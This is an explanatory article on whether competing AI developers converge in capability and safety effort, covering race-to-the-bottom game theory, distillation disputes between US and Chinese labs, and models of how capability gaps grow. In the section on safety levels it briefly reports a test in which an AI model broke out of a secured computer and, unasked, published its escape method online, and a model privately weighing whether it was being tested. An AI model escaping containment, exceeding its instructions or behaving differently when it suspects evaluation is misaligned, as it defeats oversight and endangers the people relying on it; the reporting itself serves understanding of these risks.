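# Whether competing AI developers converge on comparable capability and safety without coordination

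## What convergence and coordination mean

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are those whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The companies differ in how capable their models are and in safety effort, meaning the resources they devote and the delay they accept to reduce harm from those models. The question is whether competition leads them to similar levels of capability and safety effort when nobody makes them agree, and if so, what those levels are.

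In late 2026, Anthropic decided to delay pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by six weeks, as Axios reported in an article republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). Its rivals could also wait, or they could use the six weeks to get ahead.

One view is that competition keeps AI developers similarly capable and careful, since none can get far ahead and a disaster would hurt them all. The opposing view is that competition weakens safety, since a developer that takes time over safety loses ground to rivals that don't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write that a firm may fear that a rival will press ahead if it slows down, but that rivalry can also produce restraint when both sides want to avoid the same bad outcome. People inside the industry mostly describe the pressure to keep going. In *Pacing the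 Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The claim that many AI systems would check one another is separate, since it is about the systems rather than the companies.

### Alike is not the same as safe

Convergence means that the differences between developers shrink over time. Developers can converge in capability without converging in safety, or the reverse. They can also converge at any level, including a low one, as when five developers all skip the same test.

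*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how, if every company cuts its safety effort to gain speed, each ends up in about the same position as if all had been careful, but with a riskier system. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety effort in response to one another until all make less effort than they would jointly choose. In a race to the top, rivals raise safety effort in response to one another because customers, staff or the public reward it. The paper also proposes a standard for adequate safety, which is that most people would tolerate the risk of harm given its severity, and that the evidence behind the risk estimate is acceptable too.

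| | Safety alike and adequate | Safety alike and inadequate | Safety uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability close** | Level rivals, all careful | Level rivals, all careless | Level rivals; the least careful may endanger the rest |
| **Capability far apart** | A careful leader, with careful followers behind it | A careless leader, with careless followers behind it | Much depends on whether the leader is the careful one |

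The uneven column matters because some of the risk is a shared hazard, a possible disaster that would harm every developer, no matter which one caused it. Where that hazard is large, good average safety across developers is not very reassuring.

Convergence in capability may also affect safety. Askell and colleagues note that a leading company has less reason to trade safety for speed the further it is ahead of the company in second place. By that reasoning, convergence in capability could lower safety. But a leader that becomes careless faces no pressure to match a safer rival if it has no close rivals, and a company that expects a rival to match every advance immediately may see little reason to rush. The effect of near-equal capability on safety therefore has to be worked out case by case.

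### Score gaps and time lags

Developers can be converging in capability when compared by score but not when compared by time, or the reverse. A capability gap is the difference in score between two developers' best models on a stated measure at one date. A time lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same score.

One measure of capability is the length of task a model can complete, expressed as the time a person would need for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risk, used this measure when it said that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As an illustration, if this length doubles every four months and a follower is always four months behind the leader, the follower's model can complete 4-hour tasks when the leader's can complete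 8-hour tasks. A year later, after three doublings, the lengths are 32 and 64 hours. The lag is still four months and the follower's length is still half the leader's, but the difference has grown from 4 hours to 32.

If the follower lags by *l* months and the length doubles every *d* months, the follower manages a fraction 2^(−*l*/*d*) of the leader's length. In the example, a lag of eight months would leave it at a quarter. A lag of four months would have the same effect if progress sped up and the length doubled every two months. A follower can therefore keep its lag constant and still fall further behind in proportion because the whole field has accelerated.

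Whether to measure the gap in months or in hours depends on the purpose. If a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out a 32-hour task, the leader in the example gets there in month 8 and the follower in month 12, which leaves four months to learn from the leader's experience. For a customer who pays for hours of finished work, the difference in hours may matter more. Tests with a maximum score can mislead in the opposite direction. Once the leader is at 98%, its score can barely rise, so the follower closes the score gap even if it is still just as many months behind.

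Theoretical models avoid the difficulty by defining a unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh treat each firm's capability as the sum of its past development speeds, with a maximum speed of one, and define the capability gap as the difference between the two firms' sums. A follower can therefore catch up only if the leader goes slower than full speed.

Outside such a model, the lag itself can change. It shortens through spillovers, which are knowledge or capability that rivals gain without paying the full cost, for instance through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It lengthens when being ahead helps a developer progress faster, as may happen when it uses its own models for research. Current gap figures reflect the combined effect of these forces at one point in time.

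### Three meanings of a safety level

People who call one developer safer than another may be comparing the developers' practices, their models' behaviour, or the risk that remains after both have reduced it as far as they can. Practices include the tests a developer runs, the safeguards it applies, and the releases it postpones. Many developers set these out in a safety framework, a published policy that ties named dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Behaviour includes how often a model deceives users or helps with crimes.

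Safety practices and model behaviour can improve while the remaining risk rises, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited set of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that the company's monitoring had improved since its previous model, and that the new model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, meaning the closest in its conduct to what the company intends. The report nevertheless put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

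Anthropic explained this in the system card, the test report that accompanies the model, by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice by leading them up harder climbs. A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, its work is harder to follow, and users give it more freedom. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, and then, unasked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own product, though it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the risk.

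Two developers can therefore run identical tests and still differ in remaining risk if one has the stronger model. Risk can also rise across an industry while its practices stay the same. This is why people are interested in pacing, which means advancing capability no faster than safety work advances.

Of the three, remaining risk is what the public would most like to know and the hardest to observe. Behaviour in tests is an imperfect guide to it. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

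### Nash equilibrium and externality

Arguments about where competition leads often use an idea from economics, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each firm, where no firm gains by changing only its own choice. Firms can reach one without communicating, which makes it a natural prediction for competition without coordination.

In this example with invented numbers, two firms each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If both make the same choice, each earns 100. If only one rushes, it earns 120 and its careful rival earns 60. The extra 20 is a first-mover advantage, the gain from arriving or deploying before rivals. But each firm that rushes adds to the chance of a disaster that wipes out the earnings of both. The table shows earnings multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens, for three sizes of the added risk.

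| Risk added by each firm that rushes | Both careful | One rushes (rusher / careful firm) | Both rush | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 each | 108 / 54 | 80 each | Both rush |
| 20 points | 100 each | 96 / 48 | 60 each | Both careful, or both rush |
| 30 points | 100 each | 84 / 42 | 40 each | Both careful |

At 10 points, each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 108 instead of 100 if the rival is careful, and 80 instead of 54 if the rival rushes. Both firms therefore rush and get 80 each, although both would have got 100 by being careful. At 30 points, each firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. At 20 points, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so the same two firms could both rush or both be careful. The two firms end up alike in every row, but how safe they are varies. Fudenberg and Koh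 find a similar three-way division in a much fuller model.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone who had no part in making it. In the 10-point row, a firm that starts to rush against a careful rival gains 8. The rival loses 46, of which 40 is lost business and 6 is its share of the new danger. The 6 is an externality, and the rushing firm has no reason to count it. Even if it did, it would still come out 2 ahead. If a disaster would also cost the public 1,000, the added 10 points of risk impose an expected cost of 100 on people outside both firms, compared with the rushing firm's gain of 8.

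Askell and colleagues use the everyday example of a Volkswagen recall over brakes that could have injured pedestrians as well as the cars' owners. They conclude that companies will tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the hazard externality from two other causes of racing, competing for the prize and discounting the future.

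Agreement between competitors is not always good. Askell and colleagues point out that firms in a price war would also be better off if they all agreed to stop, but their customers mostly benefit from it.

### Where coordination begins

Coordination here means an agreement between developers, or a rule that binds them all. In practice, developers' conduct can be coordinated to varying degrees.

Independent choice is at one end. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any leading lab could slow down alone at any time. Companies that choose independently may still act alike. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of gasoline stations that all raise prices because crude oil has become more expensive. Developers might likewise adopt the same safeguard because they have the same customers.

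A company can also respond to a rival's actions without coordinating with it. The FTC, for example, allows a firm to match a competitor's price as long as no agreement lies behind the decision. Such responses can improve safety or weaken it. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between a safe and an unsafe move based on their opponent's previous behaviour and their own place in the race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe one.

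The next case is the one-sided conditional pledge, in which a developer announces that it will do something if its rivals do. In the 20-point row above, a believable pledge might be enough to move both firms from rushing to taking care. It binds nobody else, so it is not yet coordination. But it already makes competition lawyers uneasy. The FTC says that concerns can arise when a company publicly offers to raise its prices if its rival does the same.

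The events of 12 September 2026 are a borderline case between convergence and coordination. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development, and that the four biggest labs had endorsed one within nine hours. Their statements seem better classed as parallel responses than as an agreement, because no company took on a specific duty to another. However, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that an antitrust suit filed that month claims the four companies coordinated to slow AI development.

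Developers are coordinating once they jointly accept a commitment, even a weak one such as the voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House on 29 September. Working together on safety research, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes, would also count. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, goes further and suggests that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it. Joint commitments carry antitrust risk, which *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses in a guide for lawyers. The FTC says that competitors may draw scrutiny if they discuss research and development plans, and a pact on the pace of development would be almost entirely about such plans.

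Binding law is the strongest form of coordination. In a second essay, which Axios covered, Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complies. His suggestions included independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that it would set rules large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot.

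American competition authorities define coordination more broadly. The Justice Department's *Guideline 3*, on mergers, includes tacit coordination, in which firms compete less aggressively merely by observing and responding to one another. That definition suits a regulator worried about prices but would fit the question about AI poorly, because it would class every case of mutual restraint as coordination and so rule out by definition the possibility that competition alone makes developers careful.

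Even with the narrower meaning, the record contains few clear cases. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The September accord then added a joint promise. If several developers adopted the same safeguard in October 2026, they may have been keeping that promise, preparing for a law, copying a rival or responding to the same customers, and the date alone would not be enough to tell which.

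## How a lagging developer catches up

The first developer to reach a capability runs many experiments that fail. Later developers can skip some of these experiments because they learn the leader's results through papers, people, products and sometimes theft. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that when a leader speeds up, it often speeds up its competitors too. How far that holds depends on the channel through which the knowledge spreads. The speeds in this table are rough.

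| Channel | What passes | How fast | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods and test results | At once, plus the time to rebuild them | Secrecy; a reader's lack of chips |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how, including what failed | Weeks to months | Trade-secret law; pay |
| Chips and cloud services | Computing power | Days to rent, months or years to build | Price; supply; export controls |
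| Open-weight releases | A working model | The day of release | A developer's choice to keep its model closed |
| Distillation | Selected skills of a model | Weeks to months | Account bans; hidden reasoning |
| Theft | A model's parameters, or the recipe for it | As soon as someone copies the files | Security |
| Knowing that a result is possible | Confidence to invest in it | At once, then months of work | Very little, once the product is public |

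### Channels other than distillation

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Arbel and Tokson describe how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Publishing a method makes it available to every developer at once, but only those with the chips, data and engineers can use it.

A lagging developer can learn what papers leave out, such as which training runs failed, by hiring a competitor's staff. Arbel and Tokson list poaching researchers among the main ways to catch up, though they give no figures. Trade-secret law forbids engineers to take documents to a new job, but they still remember what they learned. California, where many American developers are based, also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor.

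Access to chips determines how much knowledge a lagging developer can use. Any company with enough money can buy or rent chips unless a law forbids it, such as the American export controls that bar Chinese buyers from getting the most advanced ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists smuggling, renting hardware abroad and domestic production as China's ways around the controls. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

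An open-weight release gives other developers the whole model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A company with the hardware to run an open-weight model can start from it, which limits how far behind the company needs to be. American and Chinese developers have both drawn on each other's work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. According to Fortune (2026), two American companies used Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build a coding agent, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

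Theft could help a lagging developer just as much, and sooner. Arbel and Tokson note at least one known breach of a major AI company's systems and think others may have gone undetected. A thief who copies a model's parameters still needs chips to run it, and the stolen model falls behind as the original developer trains the next one.

A lagging developer can also benefit just from knowing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. This is Arbel and Tokson's main example, but OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did this, it learned more from OpenAI than that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson also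 give two counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Competitors have known for decades that both are possible, but they haven't caught up because they lack the factories and manufacturing skill.

### Distillation step by step

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the model in training the student. A developer that wants its student to program better might proceed like this:

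1. It writes a large number of programming tasks and sends them to the teacher.
2. It stores the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if that is visible.
3. It removes duplicates and mistakes, sometimes using the teacher as the checker.
4. It trains the student to predict the stored answers piece by piece, which adjusts the student's parameters until it produces similar answers itself.
5. It gives the student new tasks and rewards it for solving them. The teacher can act as the judge where success is hard to check automatically.

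CNAS explains that the stages reinforce one another. A student that has learned from good answers can solve more of the tasks in step 5, so it learns more from those tasks.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that appeared in The Straits Times in November 2026, includes a fairly small case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appealed to developers short of computing power because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

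Companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and they can train on more than an outsider can. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how an authorised developer can train on these probabilities or on the original model's inner workings. An outsider usually gets only the text. If the developer also hides the model's reasoning, the outsider sees the answer to a hard problem but not the steps that led to it, so outsiders now mainly target the hidden reasoning.

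According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much a student model gains from distillation depends partly on the number of outputs it learns from and partly on the computing power available to train it. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, though the post gives no test results. If that is right, distillation brings developers closer in capability but not in safety.

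### Accusations and replies

The public dispute began in early 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that came close to the leaders while using less computing power. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In February 2026, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had not publicly responded as of 23 February. In its letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also claimed that Chinese groups had moved from collecting reasoning to using multi-stage pipelines, which resemble the steps above.

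On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the developers from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

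CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It concludes that even a third of this total would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1, but a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The exchanges were also split very unequally among the three developers. If DeepSeek's were of average length, they came to between 1 and 4 billion tokens, fewer than R1's worked examples. By these figures, the February disclosure is much stronger evidence about MiniMax than about DeepSeek.

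Anthropic's later counts are much higher. In June it told two senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million, and DeepSeek's total for 14 days in July at 12.1 million (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). By those figures, DeepSeek collected more exchanges on an average day in that period than in the whole campaign Anthropic disclosed in February.

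The sharpest argument was over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* mentions an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This support is circumstantial, because a model could also learn to do this from Claude conversations posted online. Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

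China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to be the explanation. That argument is weaker if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

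On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI described an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems, and it wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group. The peak came a week after K3's release, so whatever Moonshot gained then could have helped a later model but not K3.

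Most of this evidence comes from American companies that compete with the accused developers and want government protection from them. Still, the companies describe similar methods, and large-scale distillation seems likely. How much it contributed is much less clear. Three American security agencies wrote in September that it forms "the core" of Chinese developers' strategy, CyberScoop reported. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS, which has no doubt about the threat, concedes that measuring the contribution directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming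 tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract or because they put their limited resources into the skills that sell.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

A lagging developer can gain on a leader's existing models without seeing their outputs, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and it comes from better designs, training methods and data. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present model after log *k* / log *g* years, provided it has learned the newer methods.

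Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) puts it at about 3. Epoch AI estimated about 6 in December 2025. In the same month, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave 16 to 60 for catch-up. The table applies the formula to a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power.

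| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time to match the leader's present model |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, which leaves out most of what later stages of training add, such as skill at long reasoning. Epoch's figure is based on more recent models' test scores. The MIRI analysis estimates how little computing power a later model needs to match a score already reached. That estimate includes whatever followers gain from the leader, including through distillation, where the student's total leaves out the computing power used to train the teacher.

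The estimated saving also depends on which models are compared. In Epoch's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly higher overall than Grok 4, released six months earlier by the American developer xAI, and slightly lower than OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 86 times less computing power to train than Grok 4 but only 11 times less than GPT-5, though it labels the figures for both American models speculative. Even so, if the computing power needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 3 each year, an 11-fold saving would take more than two years, and Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score in under six months. The lower estimates therefore seem too low for a follower, although one pair of models can't show by how much, or how much of the saving came from copying.

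### Yesterday's frontier and today's

None of these rates includes the cost of reaching a capability for the first time. Most of the channels also transfer only what somebody has already built, such as a model to download or distil. By the time a follower has collected a model's outputs, trained on them and released the result, the leader has usually advanced further. The leader may also have a stronger model in-house that outsiders can't query. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. According to The Insider, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests but trailed the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

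To overtake the leader, a follower needs something the leader lacks. OpenAI had such an advantage when it developed Google's transformer further than Google did. Arbel and Tokson think o1 created a similar opportunity, since it shifted the competition from computing power, where American companies were ahead, to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. They may overestimate the followers' chances, because testing algorithms also takes computing power, and CNAS describes China's computing deficit as large and growing.

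Copying can indirectly help a developer overtake the leader. A student model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to become much better than it. But when a computer can check the answers, as with a program that must pass a set of tests, the student can keep learning from its own successes and is no longer limited to the teacher's level. CNAS points out that distillation also frees the follower's own chips for original research, since the teacher runs on American hardware. However, the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on the technique could stifle innovation and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

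A follower can also get ahead because the leader slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no spillovers between developers, this is the only way a follower can get ahead. Even without overtaking anyone, a follower can win customers by charging less. Fortune reports that K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

### Channels that have narrowed

Developers can close some of these channels themselves. A developer may now disclose much less than Google did in 2017, as OpenAI's silence about o1 shows, and many American developers hide their models' reasoning. Some also limit who can use their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Buyers got around this through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

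In October, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. This is the company's own measurement, and it may not cover every way distillers get data. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Claude and promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of that traffic. Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection.

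Developers coordinate part of this defence. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about copying attempts, according to The Insider. These competitors are cooperating to keep other developers further behind than competition alone would leave them.

Governments control the supply of chips. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced further limits on China's access to them. Anthropic argues that distillation makes such limits more necessary, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. Training the student model does need them, but generating the data depends much less on China's supply, because that happens on the American side. Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers build on American models. Both can be true, since a shortage of chips slows a follower while distillation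 helps it get more out of the chips it has.

Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that the controls do not cover distillation itself. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions for covert distillation on an industrial scale, and China has warned of countermeasures. The American government doesn't object to the technique itself. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. A ban would also be hard to enforce while developers sell access to their models, because a query meant to collect training data can look just like an ordinary customer's question. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the income from selling access to it.

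## How a leader could pull away

Blocking copiers slows the followers but doesn't speed up the leader. To pull away, a leader must turn its lead into something that produces further gains, such as money, customers or better research tools. Economists call this pattern increasing returns, because the further a firm has gone, the more it gets from its next step.

### Training costs and capital

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers use it, and serving each customer costs comparatively little. Having ten times as many customers therefore cuts the training cost per customer to a tenth. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) adds that one model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, so selling to many industries spreads the training cost further.

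Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. They also cite an estimate that spending on frontier training had grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year for 15 years. If that growth continued, a frontier training run would cost about $350 billion in 2030.

The number of developers that can survive also depends on how fast the market grows. Suppose, for illustration, that customers pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $3 billion a year. Four developers can cover their costs. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples and the $12 billion doesn't grow, only one can. If both triple, four still can. Korinek and Vipra see a growing push towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several, but they don't know whether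 costs or expected profits will rise faster. They think rising costs contributed to several near-takeovers in 2024, such as Microsoft's $650 million licensing deal with the start-up Inflection, alongside which Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff.

A leader may also find it easier to raise capital. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it insisted that the investors not fund its rivals. A leader can use the money to buy chips, which help it attract researchers, who prefer employers with enough computing power for cutting-edge work. A newcomer often has to pay them extra to move.

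But investors fund companies they expect to succeed, and that can include newcomers with a credible plan. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-rated models. Korinek and Vipra concluded in 2024 that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market, but each further rise in training costs leaves fewer companies able to do so.

### Users and their data

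A developer with many users sees more requests and corrections, which it can use to improve its model. The better model may then attract more users. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that this data is especially useful for unusual requests, which a developer can't easily anticipate.

User data probably gives a leader only a modest advantage. Korinek and Vipra note that it is not the main source of improvement in these models. They also cite work by Gans showing that data can favour the lagging firm if returns to additional data diminish quickly enough. For example, ten million new conversations would double the data of a follower that has ten million, but add only a tenth to a leader's hundred million.

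Switching costs may matter more. An AI assistant that has learned a user's habits, or that a company has built into its software, is inconvenient to replace even when a rival's model is just as good. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI had far more users and revenue than its competitors. Developers can therefore converge in capability while their incomes stay far apart, and the one that earns more can spend more on its next model.

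### Races between unequal firms

Money and data let a leader go faster, but a firm that is well ahead might choose to slow down. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, often through patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery wins the patent.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows how an arbitrarily small head start can drive a rival out if the rival has no way to leapfrog, meaning to become the firm that expects to finish first. If the leader can match every extra effort the follower makes, the follower pays for research and still loses, so it does better to quit. If the follower can leapfrog, for example through a lucky breakthrough, it has a reason to stay and both firms compete hard.

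The result depends on a large prize for finishing first. It fits frontier AI only loosely, because developers release one model after another and those in second or third place still earn money. New approaches such as o1's also give followers chances to overtake the leader.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied a race between two firms with many steps, in which luck affects each firm's progress. Both firms can see who is ahead and adjust their efforts. The leader tries harder than the follower because it is closer to the prize and its effort is more likely to succeed. Both try hardest when they are close together. A lead therefore tends to grow, though a run of bad luck can undo it.

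Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the gap between two competing firms tends to grow or shrink. They found several effects, one of which is that the firms tend to move towards whatever position gives them the greater joint payoff. A simplified version shows why. Suppose each firm earns *E* when they are level, and the leader earns *L* and the follower *F* when they are apart. If the follower catches up, the leader loses *L* − *E* and the follower gains *E* − *F*. The leader has more at stake if *L* + *F* is greater than 2*E*, that is, if the two firms together earn more when they are apart.

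Suppose a leader earns 100 and a follower earns 10. If the follower catches up and they undercut each other's prices until each earns 40, the leader loses 60 and the follower gains 30, so the leader has the stronger reason to spend. If they serve different customers and each earns 60 after the follower catches up, the leader loses 40 and the follower gains 50, so the follower has the stronger reason.

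The AI market of 2024 looked more like the first case. Korinek and Vipra reported that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. On this reasoning, close competition gives a leader a strong reason to pull away from its rivals. The competition could weaken if developers specialise, say in programming or in video.

Two features of AI complicate these results. A follower that can copy the leader may catch up even with less effort. These older models also leave out the shared hazard, which can give a leader a reason to stop and wait in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

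### A simple equation for the gap

The forces that widen a gap can be put together with those that close it in one equation. The equation and its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any of these papers. Let *G* be the capability gap in points on some test. It changes at the rate

*d* + (*f* − *k*)*G*

where *d* is the number of points a year that the leader gains through extra effort. For each point of lead, the leader gains a further *f* points a year through feedback from being ahead, and the follower recovers *k* points a year by catching up.

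If *k* is greater than *f*, the gap settles at *d*/(*k* − *f*), where widening and narrowing balance. The table starts with no gap between the developers and sets *d* at 5 and *k* at 1.5.

| Feedback *f* | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 19.7 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | Grows without limit |
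| 2.0 | 6.5 | 17.2 | 111.8 | Grows without limit |

A small change in feedback can have a very large effect when *f* is close to *k*, but the effect takes years to appear. After one year the gaps for 1.4 and 1.5 differ by only 0.2 points, which is probably too little to notice in real test scores. So a gap's stability over a year or two is weak evidence that it will stay stable.

A leader can also widen the gap by making itself harder to copy. With *f* at 0.5, lowering *k* from 1.5 to 1.0 raises the final gap from 5 points to 10.

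The follower may try harder than the leader, which makes *d* negative. If *d* is −5, *f* is 2.0 and *k* is 1.5, a lead of less than 10 points disappears, while a lead of more than 10 keeps growing. One lucky breakthrough could then decide which developer pulls away.

### AI that speeds up AI research

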